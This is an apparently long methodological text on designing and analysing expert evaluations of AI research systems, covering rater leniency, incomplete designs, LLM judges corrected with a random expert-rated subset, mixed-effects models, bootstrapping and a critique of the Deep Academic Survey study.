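Suppose a single score has variance $\sigma^2$ after removing task difficulty and rater leniency, ignoring raters' lasting preferences. With ten tasks and three of the six reports read on each, the estimated difference between two systems has variance $\sigma^2/2$. Spending the same 30 readings on all six reports for five tasks would reduce that variance to $2\sigma^2/5$. Reading only three reports per task therefore yields a fifth less information per reading and requires twice as many tasks.

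The table uses the earlier illustrative variances and ten experts, with one expert per task.

| Plan | Tasks | Reports read | Standard error of a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems, both read | 300 | 600 | 0.22 |
| Six systems, all read | 100 | 600 | 0.30 |
| Six systems, three read per task | 200 | 600 | 0.32 |
| Six systems, three read per task | 100 | 300 | 0.42 |

The incomplete plan loses little precision for the same amount of reading, but at 15 hours per task, the extra 100 tasks would take 1,500 hours, so the plan makes most sense when tasks take little time.

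### Keeping harsh and lenient raters comparable

Differences in experts' leniency cancel out of the comparison when every expert reads every system's reports equally often. They matter when reports must meet an absolute standard or when experts read different mixtures of systems. The evaluator then needs some reports that several experts have read. In an example from Winsteps' *Subsets.txt*, a help page for rating software, separate pairs of judges score different people. Betty gets the highest score, but we can't tell from the data whether she was the best or had the most lenient judges.

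Many evaluators try to correct for leniency with *z-scores*, subtracting a rater's average from each of that rater's scores and dividing by the rater's standard deviation. Riley and colleagues recommend this only weakly. It stops harsh raters, whose scores vary more, from dominating the result. In simulated studies, it helped most when translations were ungrouped or workloads were unequal; otherwise the gain was often small.

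Z-scores can also create errors. *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021), a study of an annual translation contest, gives a simple example. A score of 50 becomes a z-score of 0 if the rater's other scores are 25, 50 and 75. It becomes 0.39 if the others are 0, 25 and 75, and −0.39 if they are 25, 75 and 100. The rater may be equally strict in all three cases but have read better or worse translations.

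This changed real rankings. Knowles removed the top system from past contests and recalculated the z-scores, which shouldn't affect the order of the others. In contests where nearly every batch of work included all the systems, the order changed in none of the 21 rankings. Where batches often left systems out, it changed in 17 of 25, although many of the changes were swaps between systems with similar scores.

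One remedy is a *calibration set*, a group of reports that every rater scores. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, studied sets of up to 100 sentences. One rater never scored below 52 out of 100, while most others scored some of the same sentences below 25. Another gave every sentence a score between 83 and 87. These differences must come from the raters, because they all read the same text. Z-scores based on a calibration set can correct for differences in raters' averages and spreads, but not for a rater's habit of using only a few points on the scale.

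Calibration takes a lot of expert time when reports are long. Reading all six reports on each of three shared tasks takes an expert nearly five hours. With a residual variance of 2.0, the difference in leniency between two experts, estimated from their scores on those 18 reports, would have a standard error of about 0.5 points, so only large differences would be detectable.

It takes less work to use the tasks that two experts already share. In the earlier plan with ten experts and 30 tasks read twice, the evaluator can arrange the experts in a ring so that each shares three tasks with each neighbour. Pairing them off would leave five pairs that share no tasks with each other. Riley and colleagues' German raters formed such a ring of overlapping groups, while their two groups of Chinese raters had no documents in common.

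Experts can be compared more precisely with a common set than with a ring. *Many-Facet Rasch Designs* (DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat, 2023) found that when most exams get a single rating, it is best for all raters to score the same linking set. If all ten experts used their six shared readings on the same six tasks, the standard error for comparing two experts on opposite sides of the ring would fall by more than half. But the evaluation would cover 24 fewer different tasks, so a common set is worthwhile mainly for absolute standards.

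In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), four audiologists rated simulated consultations, with two scoring each consultation. Every rater was assigned a balanced mix of AI and human consultations. One rater scored only the Chinese cases, but the balance kept that rater's leniency from favouring either the AI or the human audiologists.

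### Close systems are harder to judge

Hwang and colleagues found that agreement fell from 73.1% for the best system against the worst to 55.3% for the two best. It also fell when three systems were compared at a time, from 64.1% for three widely spaced systems to 57.0% for the three best. If experts compared each pair about equally often, the two-system figures rest on roughly 40 comparisons each, so the exact size of the first drop is uncertain.

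Planning a hard comparison with an agreement figure from an easy one can therefore leave the study with too few tasks. Under the generous assumptions that there are no ties and that all disagreement comes from random lapses, agreement of 73.1% would mean that each expert picks the better system 84% of the time, which takes 15 tasks to detect. Agreement of 55.3% would mean that each expert picks it 66% of the time, which takes 72 tasks.

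### Dropping weak systems after a first round

When some systems are probably much weaker, the evaluator can test all six briefly and spend the rest of the budget on the ones that remain. A first round with 100 tasks and three reports per task has a standard error of 0.42. If the evaluator drops any system that scores more than 1 point behind the leader, a system that is truly as good as the best has less than a 5% chance of being dropped, while one that is truly 2 points behind has about a 99% chance of being dropped.

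The first-round scores of the systems that advance are too high, because luck helped some of them advance. If all six systems were equally good, the leader would still appear about 0.4 points better than it is. The safest approach is to set the selection rule in advance, use new tasks in the second round, and base the final comparison only on those tasks.

Suppose three systems remain after the first round, and the ten experts read all three reports on 100 new tasks. The second round has a standard error of 0.30 and needs a correction for only three pairwise comparisons, so its intervals extend about 0.9 points either side. Using the same total of 600 readings and 200 tasks to compare all six systems in a single round would give intervals of about 1.3 points either side.

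New tasks don't remove luck in the choice of raters. If the same experts rate both rounds, a system that reached the second round because it suits their tastes will keep that advantage. This matters little with ten experts who disagree only mildly, but a small panel should add new experts for the second round.

Combining the data from both rounds requires a method that accounts for the selection. Sargent and colleagues developed one for platforms that keep changing which models they compare. It weights each verdict by one divided by the probability that the platform would choose that pair of models. If the platform chose one pair half the time and another 5% of the time, each verdict on the rarer pair would count ten times as much.

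The method requires every pair to keep some minimum chance of selection, so an evaluator should compare weak systems less often instead of dropping them. It also assumes that verdicts come from a steady stream of independent users. Ten experts who each judge dozens of tasks don't fit that assumption, so the intervals would be too narrow for a claim about experts in general.

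## Using automatic judges to reduce the number of expert ratings

Comparing six systems on 100 tasks takes 600 expert readings. *DEER*'s automatic scoring cost $0.50 to $1 per report, so at that rate a language model could score the same 600 reports for $300 to $600.

Some evaluators replace the experts with such an LLM judge and report only its scores. Others first check the judge against a small set of expert ratings, then leave those ratings out of the final estimate if the agreement looks good. A few use the judge to supplement the experts: the judge scores every report, experts rate a random sample of them, and the final estimate combines the two. Only this third use corrects the judge's bias.

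### Why good agreement isn't enough

Suppose systems A and B are equally good, so experts prefer each on half the tasks. If a judge agrees with the experts on 85% of tasks but picks A whenever it disagrees, it will prefer A on 65% of tasks. With 194 tasks, a test on the judge's verdicts would almost always wrongly find A significantly better, and adding tasks would make this error even more likely.

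The September 2026 study *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, which introduces the evalstats software package, simulated many biased judges. For ratings from 1 to 5, false positives were most common when agreement measures such as the intraclass correlation were between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. The false positive rate returned to the intended 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. This is probably because a judge's bias is more likely to produce a significant result when there is less random error to hide it. The exact peak depends on the biases simulated, so the result doesn't justify using a worse judge.

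One of the study's worked examples uses artificial data to compare AI feedback written in two styles. The plain style was truly 1.5 points better out of 25, but it was also shorter, and the simulated judge gave longer feedback higher scores. The judge's intraclass correlation with human ratings was 0.83, yet it scored the plain style 0.08 points lower than the other style over 60 items. After its scores were corrected with human ratings of 15 items in each style, the plain style was 1.43 points ahead, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

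### Correcting the judge with a random subset

For two research systems, the correction works like this:

1. Both systems write reports on every task, say 400, and the judge scores all 800 reports.
2. The evaluator draws 40 tasks at random. Experts rate both systems' reports on those tasks without seeing the judge's scores.
3. The evaluator compares the judge's lead for A with the experts' lead on the 40 tasks.
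4. The evaluator uses the difference to correct the judge's lead on all 400.

Suppose A's average lead is 0.9 points in the judge's ratings of the 400 tasks. On the 40 tasks that experts also rated, A leads by 1.0 points in the judge's ratings but only 0.4 in the experts'. The judge's ratings overstate A's lead by 0.6 points on those 40 tasks, and subtracting that from 0.9 gives a corrected lead of 0.3 points.

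This method is called *prediction-powered inference*. Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe both this basic version and a refinement that gives the judge's scores a weight $\lambda$. Let $\bar{y}_n$ be the experts' average lead for A on the $n$ tasks they rated, $\bar{x}_n$ the judge's average lead on the same tasks, and $\bar{x}_N$ the judge's average lead on all $N$ tasks. The estimate is

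$$\bar{y}_n + \lambda(\bar{x}_N - \bar{x}_n)$$

A weight of 1 gives the 0.3 points above, and a weight of 0 leaves out the judge's scores and gives the experts' 0.4. A weight of 0.6 gives 0.4 + 0.6 × (0.9 − 1.0) = 0.34. This is lower than the experts' estimate because the judge's scores suggest that the 40 tasks happened to favour A slightly more than the full set did.

Random sampling makes $\bar{x}_n$ equal to $\bar{x}_N$ on average, so the estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, even if the judge has a large and unknown bias. If experts instead choose the tasks they find easiest, the estimate may be biased, because the judge's errors on those tasks may differ from its errors on the rest. The evaluator also shouldn't adjust the judge's prompt after seeing its disagreements with the experts on the 40 tasks, because the judge would then look more accurate on them than on the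 other 360.

### How many expert ratings a judge is worth

Let $\rho$ be the correlation, across tasks, between the judge's lead for A and the experts' lead. The best weight is $\rho$ times the standard deviation of the experts' leads, divided by that of the judge's leads. With this weight, each expert lead splits into a part that the judge's lead predicts and a remainder uncorrelated with it. If the experts' leads have variance $\sigma^2$, the predictable part has variance $\rho^2\sigma^2$ and the remainder has $(1-\rho^2)\sigma^2$. The estimate averages the first over all $N$ tasks but the second over only the $n$ tasks that experts rated:

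$$\text{Var} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{\rho^2}{N} + \frac{1-\rho^2}{n}\right)$$

Experts rating $n_{\text{eff}}$ tasks without a judge would have a variance of $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2\left(1 - \dfrac{n}{N}\right)}$$

With 40 expert-rated tasks, 400 judge-scored tasks and a correlation of 0.6, the denominator is 1 − 0.36 × 0.9 = 0.676, so the study is as precise as one with about 59 expert-rated tasks. The table shows the same calculation for other judges and numbers of tasks.

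| Correlation of leads | 100 judge-scored tasks | 400 judge-scored tasks | Unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 42 | 44 | 44 |
| 0.6 | 51 | 59 | 63 |
| 0.8 | 65 | 94 | 111 |
| 0.9 | 78 | 148 | 211 |

If the judge's leads vary as much as the experts', using a weight of 1 instead of 0.6 reduces the 59 to about 49, and at correlations below 0.5, a weight of 1 is worse than ignoring the judge.

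In the evalstats study's simulations with 1,000 judge-scored items, a squared correlation of 0.4 between judge and human scores multiplied the effective sample size by 1.57 on average, and a squared correlation of 0.6 multiplied it by about 2.3. At 0.2, the gain could be as small as 6%. The study therefore recommends aiming for a squared correlation of at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63) and dropping any judge below 0.2. It also recommends at least 30 human-rated items per system, and the software reports no corrected results with fewer than 15.

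Forty tasks give only a rough estimate of the correlation between judge and expert scores. If the observed correlation is 0.6, the 95% interval runs from about 0.36 to 0.77, so adding the judge's scores to 40 expert-rated tasks could give the same precision as anywhere from 45 to 85 tasks rated by experts alone.

Noisy expert ratings also limit the correlation. If the reliability of one expert's lead on one task is 0.3, even a perfect judge can't reach a squared correlation above 0.3, which is below the recommended 0.4. Averaging three experts per task raises the limit to 0.56.

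A published correlation between judge and expert scores for single reports can be misleading, because the two may agree mainly about which tasks are hard. Suppose task difficulty has a variance of 2, real differences between reports on the same task have a variance of 1, and the judge and the expert each add noise with a variance of 1. Their scores for single reports will correlate at 0.75, but the leads they give A over B will correlate at only 0.5, because subtracting B's score removes the task's difficulty. An evaluator who used the first figure would expect 40 expert-rated tasks to be as informative as 81, when they would be only as informative as 52.

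To plan a study, it is easier to solve for the number of tasks that experts must rate. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, a paper from May, treats the judge's scores as the first stage of sampling and the expert ratings as the second. If a study without a judge would need $n^*$ expert-rated tasks, Kim's variance formula gives

$$n = \frac{1-\rho^2}{\dfrac{1}{n^*} - \dfrac{\rho^2}{N}}$$

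In Kim's example, a study needs 200 human ratings without a judge, and the squared correlation between judge and human scores is 0.7. If the judge scores 2,000 items, 65 human ratings are enough, and with 400 items the formula gives 93. The number cannot fall below $n^*(1-\rho^2)$, which is 60 here. For the 194 tasks needed to detect a 60% win rate, a judge that has a correlation of 0.6 and scores 1,000 tasks would reduce the number experts must rate to 134, and scoring more tasks could not reduce it below about 124. Kim warns that overestimating the correlation leaves a study with too few human ratings, and suggests planning with a low value.

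### The cost of the extra tasks

These formulas assume the tasks already exist, so they leave out the time it takes to write them. In the example, having the judge score 360 extra tasks adds as much precision as having experts rate 19 more. If writing a task takes 15 hours, writing the 360 tasks would take 5,400 hours. Writing 19 tasks and having an expert spend an hour on each would take about 300.

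Even tasks that last half an hour take too much time, at 180 hours compared with 29. With one expert per task, using the judge saves time only if each extra task takes less than about three minutes. If five experts each spend an hour on every task, that limit rises to about 17 minutes.

Supplementing expert ratings with an automatic judge mainly suits evaluators who already have hundreds of tasks, perhaps from a log of real users' requests or an earlier benchmark, but can't afford enough expert time to rate them all. If a company has 40 carefully written tasks, its experts can rate every one, so a judge would add nothing.

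### Choosing which tasks experts rate

The judge's scores can also help choose which tasks the experts rate. The evaluator sorts the 400 tasks by how much the judge's scores favour A, divides them into ten groups of 40 and draws four at random from each. This prevents the sample from containing far too many tasks on which the judge favours A. The estimate is the average of the experts' ratings, without any correction or weighting.

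Liu, Zou and colleagues measured the gains from sampling and correction separately in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (October 2026). They used existing human judgements of chatbot answers, and of whether the cited evidence supported the answers of 19 question-answering systems. They revealed only a quarter of the judgements at a time and tested how closely each method estimated the average of all of them. On the chatbot data, the expected squared error was 7% to 62% higher without the ten score groups. With the groups, even the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only another 1.0% to 5.3% across all the data.

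Both methods use the judge's verdicts on which tasks favour A, so an evaluator can get most of the gain in the table above from either sampling or correction, but can't add the two gains together. Sampling in groups is simpler, though ten groups may be too many for 40 ratings. In one of Liu and colleagues' datasets with 100 ratings, five groups per task category worked better than ten.

For the 19 question-answering systems, sending more expert ratings to groups where the judge seemed unsure changed the squared error by anything from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the judge was almost certain that every answer in its top group had support, so the method cut that group's ratings from 25 to five, but people accepted only 77% of the answers. Kim considers a safer version in which the evaluator already knows that the judge is less accurate on some kinds of item. With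 squared correlations of 0.8 on half the items and 0.3 on the other half, the best division needs 94 human ratings and equal sampling needs about 101, a small enough difference that equal sampling is the sensible default.

Liu and colleagues also found that reducing the error in each system's estimated score doesn't always make it easier to identify the best system. An evaluator who needs a ranking should have experts rate every system's reports on the same tasks, so that task difficulty still cancels out of the comparison.

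### Few experts are still few experts

The correction makes the judge's scores match the ratings of the experts who took part, including the effect of their tastes. Let $V$ be those experts' average lasting preference for A, compared with experts in general. This preference raises the lead they give A on every task by $V$, so it also raises $\bar{y}_n$ by $V$. The other term in the estimate, $\lambda(\bar{x}_N - \bar{x}_n)$, contains only the judge's scores and can't remove $V$.

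In the variance formula, the judge therefore reduces the terms for tasks and residual noise but leaves the system-by-rater term alone. If experts rate $T$ of the $N$ tasks, with $k$ ratings per report and a pool of $R$ raters, the variance of A's estimated lead is about

$$2\left[\left(\frac{\sigma^2_{st}}{T} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{Tk}\right)\left(1 - \rho^2\left(1-\frac{T}{N}\right)\right) + \frac{\sigma^2_{sr}}{R}\right]$$

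The next table uses the earlier illustrative variances. In every design, experts rate the reports for 40 tasks, with three ratings per report. In designs with a judge, the judge scores 400 tasks and its scores have a correlation of 0.6 with the experts' ratings. The last column uses the cautious multiplier for the number of raters.

| Design | Standard error | Lead detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
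| 3 experts | 0.43 | 2.4 points |
| 3 experts and a judge | 0.40 | 2.2 points |
| 10 experts | 0.34 | 1.1 points |
| 10 experts and a judge | 0.29 | 0.9 points |

Dividing the same 120 comparisons among ten experts reduces the standard error much more than keeping three experts and adding an automatic judge. With three experts, the standard error would still be 0.32 even with a perfect judge and unlimited tasks.

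The confidence interval from the standard correction covers new tasks rated by the same people, so it doesn't reflect how much the results could change with different raters. This is because Kim treats human ratings as the gold standard and considers one rater per item, while the evalstats study combines several people's ratings into a single human score before the analysis. The correction does remove the judge's own persistent preference, which otherwise limits how well a single LLM judge can separate two systems.

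### Judges that share mistakes

Different models often make the same mistakes, so adding more automatic judges may not add independent opinions. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (September 2026) had 32 models label 1,000 items from each of three language tests, for example by deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Every item already had labels from 100 people. The researchers measured how closely the models' split of labels matched the human split, and then how many randomly chosen people would match it equally well.

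On the three tests, the 32 models were equivalent to 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people. The researchers estimate that doubling the panel to 64 models would add the equivalent of only 0.04, 0.12 and 0.10 people. On a separate test, a different panel of 32 models judging the toxicity of online comments was equivalent to only 1.5 people. These items are far shorter than research reports, so the exact figures may not apply to reports.

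Errors that judges share act like correlated rubric items on one report, so the same formula gives the effective sample size. As an illustration, assume that all judges' errors are equally large and that any two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.3. Three judges are then equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, ten to 2.7 and 32 to 3.1, and no number of judges can be equivalent to more than 3.3.

When experts rate a random subset of tasks, mistakes that the judges share don't bias the final estimate, but they limit the gain from adding judges. Suppose each judge's leads correlate at 0.6 with the experts' and at 0.7 with every other judge's. With one judge, the 40 expert-rated tasks give as precise an estimate as 59 would without judges. Averaging three judges raises that number to 67, and averaging ten raises it to 72. Even unlimited judges would raise it to only about 75.

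Choosing judges that differ may help more than adding judges. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two members with models that made different mistakes. This raised the panel's accuracy slightly and brought its labels closer to the split among human raters, even though the replacements were less accurate individually. They chose and tested the panels on the same items, so the improvement on new items would probably be smaller. Cowen-Breen and colleagues provide a method for dividing a fixed budget among human raters and judges that differ in price. It relies mostly on cheap judges when the budget is small and brings in expensive ones as the budget grows.

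### How well judges match experts on long reports

The most encouraging evidence comes from *DEER*, which compared five LLM judges with pairs of experts on 45 reports. When the judges scored only overall quality, their scores had an average correlation of 0.63 with the experts' ratings. Giving the judges a detailed rubric barely changed the correlation, but it rose to 0.73 when they also received notes, written by one expert and reviewed by another, on what a good report for each task should cover. The correlation between the two experts' ratings was 0.81.

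A correlation of 0.73 is high enough for a judge to be useful by the evalstats rule, but it describes scores for single reports, so the correlation for leads could be lower. Even if the 45 reports are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 0.56 to 0.84. The notes also take expert time on every task, including tasks that no expert will rate.

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, June 2026) reports worse results. Its benchmark, LongJudgeBench, has 1,944 judging problems from six datasets, with texts averaging more than 9,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Seven models judged the texts with and without rubrics and reference material. Their average accuracy was 56%, and the best combination reached 67%.

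Two of the datasets contain research reports. On 200 reports from DeepResearch Bench, the judges matched the experts' preferences 55% of the time without help and 71% with a rubric. The 71% is close to how often that benchmark's experts agreed with each other (68%), though the two studies may count ties differently. On a new set of 640 reports in their original document format, accuracy was only 42% without help and 48% with a rubric.

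Judges could score below 50% without preferring worse reports, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched ties exactly, and a refusal or failure to process a long text counted as wrong. Newer models may do better than the ones in this study.

The individual errors are more worrying for a comparison of research systems. In one case, a user asked how to simulate an electric field when a molecule's orientation is uncertain. The report covered electric-field simulation at length but gave the uncertain orientation only a few sentences. The judge scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. If one system regularly writes broad reports that neglect the specific question, a judge with this weakness will favour it across many tasks.

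An automatic judge's verdict can also depend on the order in which it sees the two texts. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order of paired pieces of creative writing, Kimi-K2.6 gave contradictory verdicts on 10.6% of pairs and GPT-4o-mini on 78.7%. Judging every pair in both orders, as Anand did, cancels a constant preference for one position.

Research proposals are shorter than reports, but judging them takes similar expertise. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score AI-written proposals. They kept 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher scored the two at least two points apart out of five and was strongly confident. The best model, Fable 5, picked the proposal that the researcher preferred 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

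With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so Fable 5's true accuracy could plausibly be from 50% to 70%. Fable 5 was also the best of 19 models, and if each model had followed its own consistent habit unrelated to quality, the top scorer would have reached about 60% on average. The result is therefore weak evidence that Fable 5 can judge proposals, and it is weaker still because the pairs overlap, with some proposals appearing in up to ten.

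Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, so it must have been right on fewer than a third of the other 18, whose proposals answered the same prompt. Those 18 pairs look most like two systems' reports on one task. But Baig and colleagues had told the researchers not to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt. The models were given the same instructions but still focused on this, and their accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points when the prompt was hidden. A research report is supposed to answer its question, so this mistake may matter less when models judge reports.

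### When to rely on a judge

Using a judge alone is most justified when the decision is easy to reverse. A developer who tests a new version of one system every day can't ask experts to read hundreds of reports each time, and the judge's biases will often affect the old and new versions similarly. A buyer could also use a judge to drop clearly weak products before experts compare the rest.

In *DEER*, automatic judges given expert notes agreed with the experts on 84% of pairs of reports, while the experts agreed with each other on 79%. This suggests that a well-guided judge may be about as useful as one more opinion on a single report. It doesn't show that the judges were better than an expert, because they were compared with the average of two experts' ratings, which is less noisy and so easier to match than one expert's.

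Relying on an automatic judge alone is much riskier for a published claim that one company's product beats another's. Reports from competing systems tend to differ in length, breadth and polish, which can mislead the judge, and checking the judge on last year's systems may not reveal a bias towards this year's. Each new comparison therefore needs its own expert ratings on a random set of tasks.

An evaluator with only three experts should usually recruit more before adding a judge. Once the pool is large enough and the tasks already exist, adding a judge carries little risk. If the judge's squared correlation with the experts is below 0.2, the evaluator can discard its scores and analyse the 40 expert-rated tasks as an ordinary study.

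## Analysing the ratings and checking a finished study

A well-planned study can still give a false result if the analysis treats every rating as independent. Steen and Markert simulated comparisons of equally good systems on 100 documents, with three ratings per summary. When the same three people gave all the ratings, an ordinary t-test found a significant difference about 40% of the time instead of 5%. To avoid this, the analysis has to treat both tasks and raters as samples, usually with a mixed-effects model or a bootstrap.

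### Mixed-effects models

A *mixed-effects model* estimates the average difference between systems while letting individual tasks and raters depart from it. With two systems and raters who read both, the simplest version uses A's leads over B. In the notation of R, a statistics language, the model is

`lead ~ 1 + (1 | task) + (1 | rater)`

The first 1 stands for A's average lead. The terms `(1 | task)` and `(1 | rater)` let that lead vary from task to task and from rater to rater. For the invented energy study, this model gives the same variances and standard error (0.90) as the hand calculation. Unlike the hand calculation, it also works when some ratings are missing.

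With more than two systems, the evaluator models the scores themselves:

`rating ~ system + (1 + system | task) + (1 + system | rater) + (1 | task:rater)`

In the rater term, the `1` is a *random intercept*, which accounts for how lenient each rater is, and `system` is a *random slope*, which accounts for each rater's lasting preferences between systems. The last term accounts for a rater marking every report on one task harshly.

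Many studies leave out the slopes. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), a comparison of AI and clinician answers in diabetes counselling, uses only intercepts for cases and raters. *ScholarEval* (2025), which compares a tool for assessing research ideas with deep research, gives each participant an intercept because some experts may rate consistently higher or lower than others. Both models adjust for leniency but treat the difference between the systems as the same for every rater. On the 24 scores in the invented study, an intercept-only model gives a standard error of 0.35 and an interval for A's lead from −0.2 to 1.2, whereas the correct interval runs from −3.4 to 4.4.

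Slopes that vary by rater can also help explain disagreement. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) models judges as differing both in severity and in how much weight they give to various features of a paper. An evaluator could use the same approach to test whether the raters who prefer B are those who give the most weight to sourcing.

These models treat the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. If that seems doubtful, the evaluator can use an ordered model like Steen and Markert's, which estimates the probability of each score.

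### Bootstrapping tasks and raters

A *bootstrap* estimates how much a result would change in a repeat study by drawing new samples from the data already collected. For the invented study, it works like this:

1. Draw four tasks at random from the four in the study. The same task can come up more than once.
2. Draw three raters in the same way.
3. Build a new table from the leads those raters gave on those tasks, and average it.
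4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages is the interval.

Suppose the first draw gives Tasks 1, 3, 3 and 4 and Raters 2, 3 and 3.

| | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Task 3 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Task 3 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Task 4 | 2 | −1 | −1 |

The twelve leads add up to −9, an average of −0.75, so B is ahead in this draw. Over all possible draws, the 95% interval runs from −1.0 to 2.0.

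As in a power simulation, the raters drawn in step 2 must stay the same for every task in that draw. Picking new raters for each task would wrongly reduce the standard deviation of the resampled averages in this example from 0.77 to 0.55.

The resampling should also match the study's design. If each expert judged different tasks, the evaluator should draw experts first and then tasks from each chosen expert's set.

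### How much tracking raters matters

Pandita, Welty, Korn and Homan measured this effect in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (May 2026). They took three datasets that record who gave each rating and resampled them in three ways.

| Resampling method | Dataset |
|---|---|
| Draw items, then one set of raters for all of them | DICES: 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by all 123 raters |
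| Draw items, then new raters for each item | All three, including D3code: 4,554 items rated for offensiveness by 4,309 people in 21 countries |
| Draw batches, then items and raters within each batch | Toxicity: 107,620 comments, in batches of 20 that share the same raters |

For each method, they simulated a better model A and a worse model B, as in the earlier simulations by Homan and colleagues. Here both models' answers came from the human ratings, but the program changed a fraction of B's at random. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as favourable to A as the one observed if the models were equally good. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

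On DICES, with 40 ratings on each of 125 conversations and 30% of B's answers changed, the p-value for accuracy was 0.045 when the simulation tracked raters and 0.019 when it didn't. Both are significant, so the mistake of not tracking raters would only make the evidence look stronger than it is. With 20% of B's answers changed, the same mistake would change the conclusion. Without tracking, 25,000 ratings gave a p-value of 0.017, but with tracking, even 50,000 ratings weren't enough for a significant result.

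These simulations measure how closely models match human labels, so the exact numbers don't apply to scores for research reports. The problem is probably worse for reports, because a panel of three averages out much less of each rater's taste than a panel of 40. The researchers also reduced DICES to five raters and resampled larger panels from them, but they acknowledge that such oversampling is a poor substitute for recruiting more raters.

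### Three to five raters

Both methods become unreliable with very few raters. The bootstrap interval above is less than half as wide as the one that uses the multiplier for three raters.

Suppose a study compares two systems using three raters and so many tasks that each rater's average lead for one system over the other is exact. When the bootstrap resamples the raters, one draw in 27 (3.7%) will consist of the most favourable rater three times, and another one in 27 will consist of the least favourable. A 95% interval cuts off only 2.5% of draws at each end, so it runs from the lowest rater's lead to the highest rater's. If the systems are equally good and each rater is equally likely to prefer either one, all three will prefer the same system in 25% of studies, and the bootstrap will give a false positive in each of those. The false positive rate is roughly 15% with five raters and about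 10% with ten.

A mixed-effects model can wrongly estimate that raters don't differ in their preferences. In the earlier example with 30 tasks and three raters, this would happen in about 26% of studies, and the model would then typically give a standard error of about 0.33 instead of 0.46. With ten raters, the wrong estimate would occur in about 3% of studies. Some software also calculates confidence intervals with a multiplier of 1.96 unless the user asks for a small-sample correction, such as the Satterthwaite or Kenward–Roger method.

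With so few raters, it is more informative to show each rater's result, along with the result when that rater is left out:

| | A's lead in this rater's scores | A's lead without this rater |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Rater 2 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Rater 3 | −1.0 | 1.25 |

The evaluator can fairly report that two of these three experts preferred A, one preferred B, and A's lead disappears without Rater 1. The evaluator can also give the interval for new tasks with the same raters, −1.1 to 2.1, but shouldn't claim anything about experts in general.

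Even if the lead remains when any one rater is left out, new raters might not agree. *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of teams making creative decisions with generative AI, had four raters. Its main effect stayed between 0.54 and 0.69 standard deviations whichever rater was left out, and every interval excluded zero, so no single rater was responsible for the result. But any two of those four analyses share two of their three raters, so their results would tend to be similar even if other raters disagreed.

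### Checking *Deep Academic Survey*

To check a finished study, a reader can ask which tasks and raters its conclusion covers, how many independent tasks and raters support it, how small a difference the design could detect, and whether the study's claims go beyond what those answers support.

*Deep Academic Survey* (Xu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents DAS, a system that writes academic literature surveys. Three evaluators from outside the team, two senior doctoral researchers and a research scientist, ranked surveys on 30 topics without seeing the systems' names. On 21 computer science topics, they compared DAS with an earlier system, AutoSurvey, and with Naive RAG, a simple baseline that drafts from the same collection of papers without detailed planning or review. On the other nine topics, they compared DAS only with Naive RAG.

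This gives 72 comparisons between pairs of systems. But each ranking of three surveys produces three of them, so the study has 30 independent topics at most. The researchers printed every ranking, which makes it possible to work out each evaluator's results:

| Wins, ties and losses for the first system | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS against Naive RAG | 26–0–4 | 27–0–3 | 27–0–3 | 27–0–3 |
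| DAS against AutoSurvey | 18–1–2 | 19–0–2 | 19–0–2 | 19–0–2 |
| AutoSurvey against Naive RAG | 12–2–7 | 14–1–6 | 15–2–4 | 15–0–6 |

For new topics judged by the same evaluators, the 95% interval for DAS's win rate against Naive RAG is 73% to 98%. A study with 30 topics can reliably detect a true win rate of about 75%, so this one was large enough to detect a difference of this size. It was too small to separate the two weaker systems, AutoSurvey and Naive RAG, because the interval for AutoSurvey's win rate, 48% to 89%, includes 50%.

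Three evaluators are usually too few for a claim about new raters, but these three disagreed about DAS and Naive RAG on only one topic. If we treat both topics and evaluators as samples and use the cautious multiplier for three raters, the lower limit for DAS's win rate is still about 65%. Any two of the evaluators agree that DAS is better on at least 26 topics. DAS's lead over Naive RAG is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, provided the evaluators resemble the people the claim is about.

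That condition is the main weakness. The paper calls the evaluators "domain experts", but according to an appendix, their expertise is in AI and in assessing academic surveys. They didn't have to verify every technical claim. On the nine topics outside computer science, which include battery materials, all three evaluators preferred DAS every time, but a battery chemist who checked the claims might have disagreed.

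The surveys also looked very different even without the names. DAS's surveys averaged 47 pages and Naive RAG's 14. An automatic judge gave DAS 5.00 out of 5 for visual material and Naive RAG 1.37. The evaluators may have partly rewarded length and illustrations. AutoSurvey's surveys averaged 112 pages, so reading everything would have meant about 4,200 pages per evaluator, or 140 hours at two minutes a page. The protocol description doesn't give reading times.

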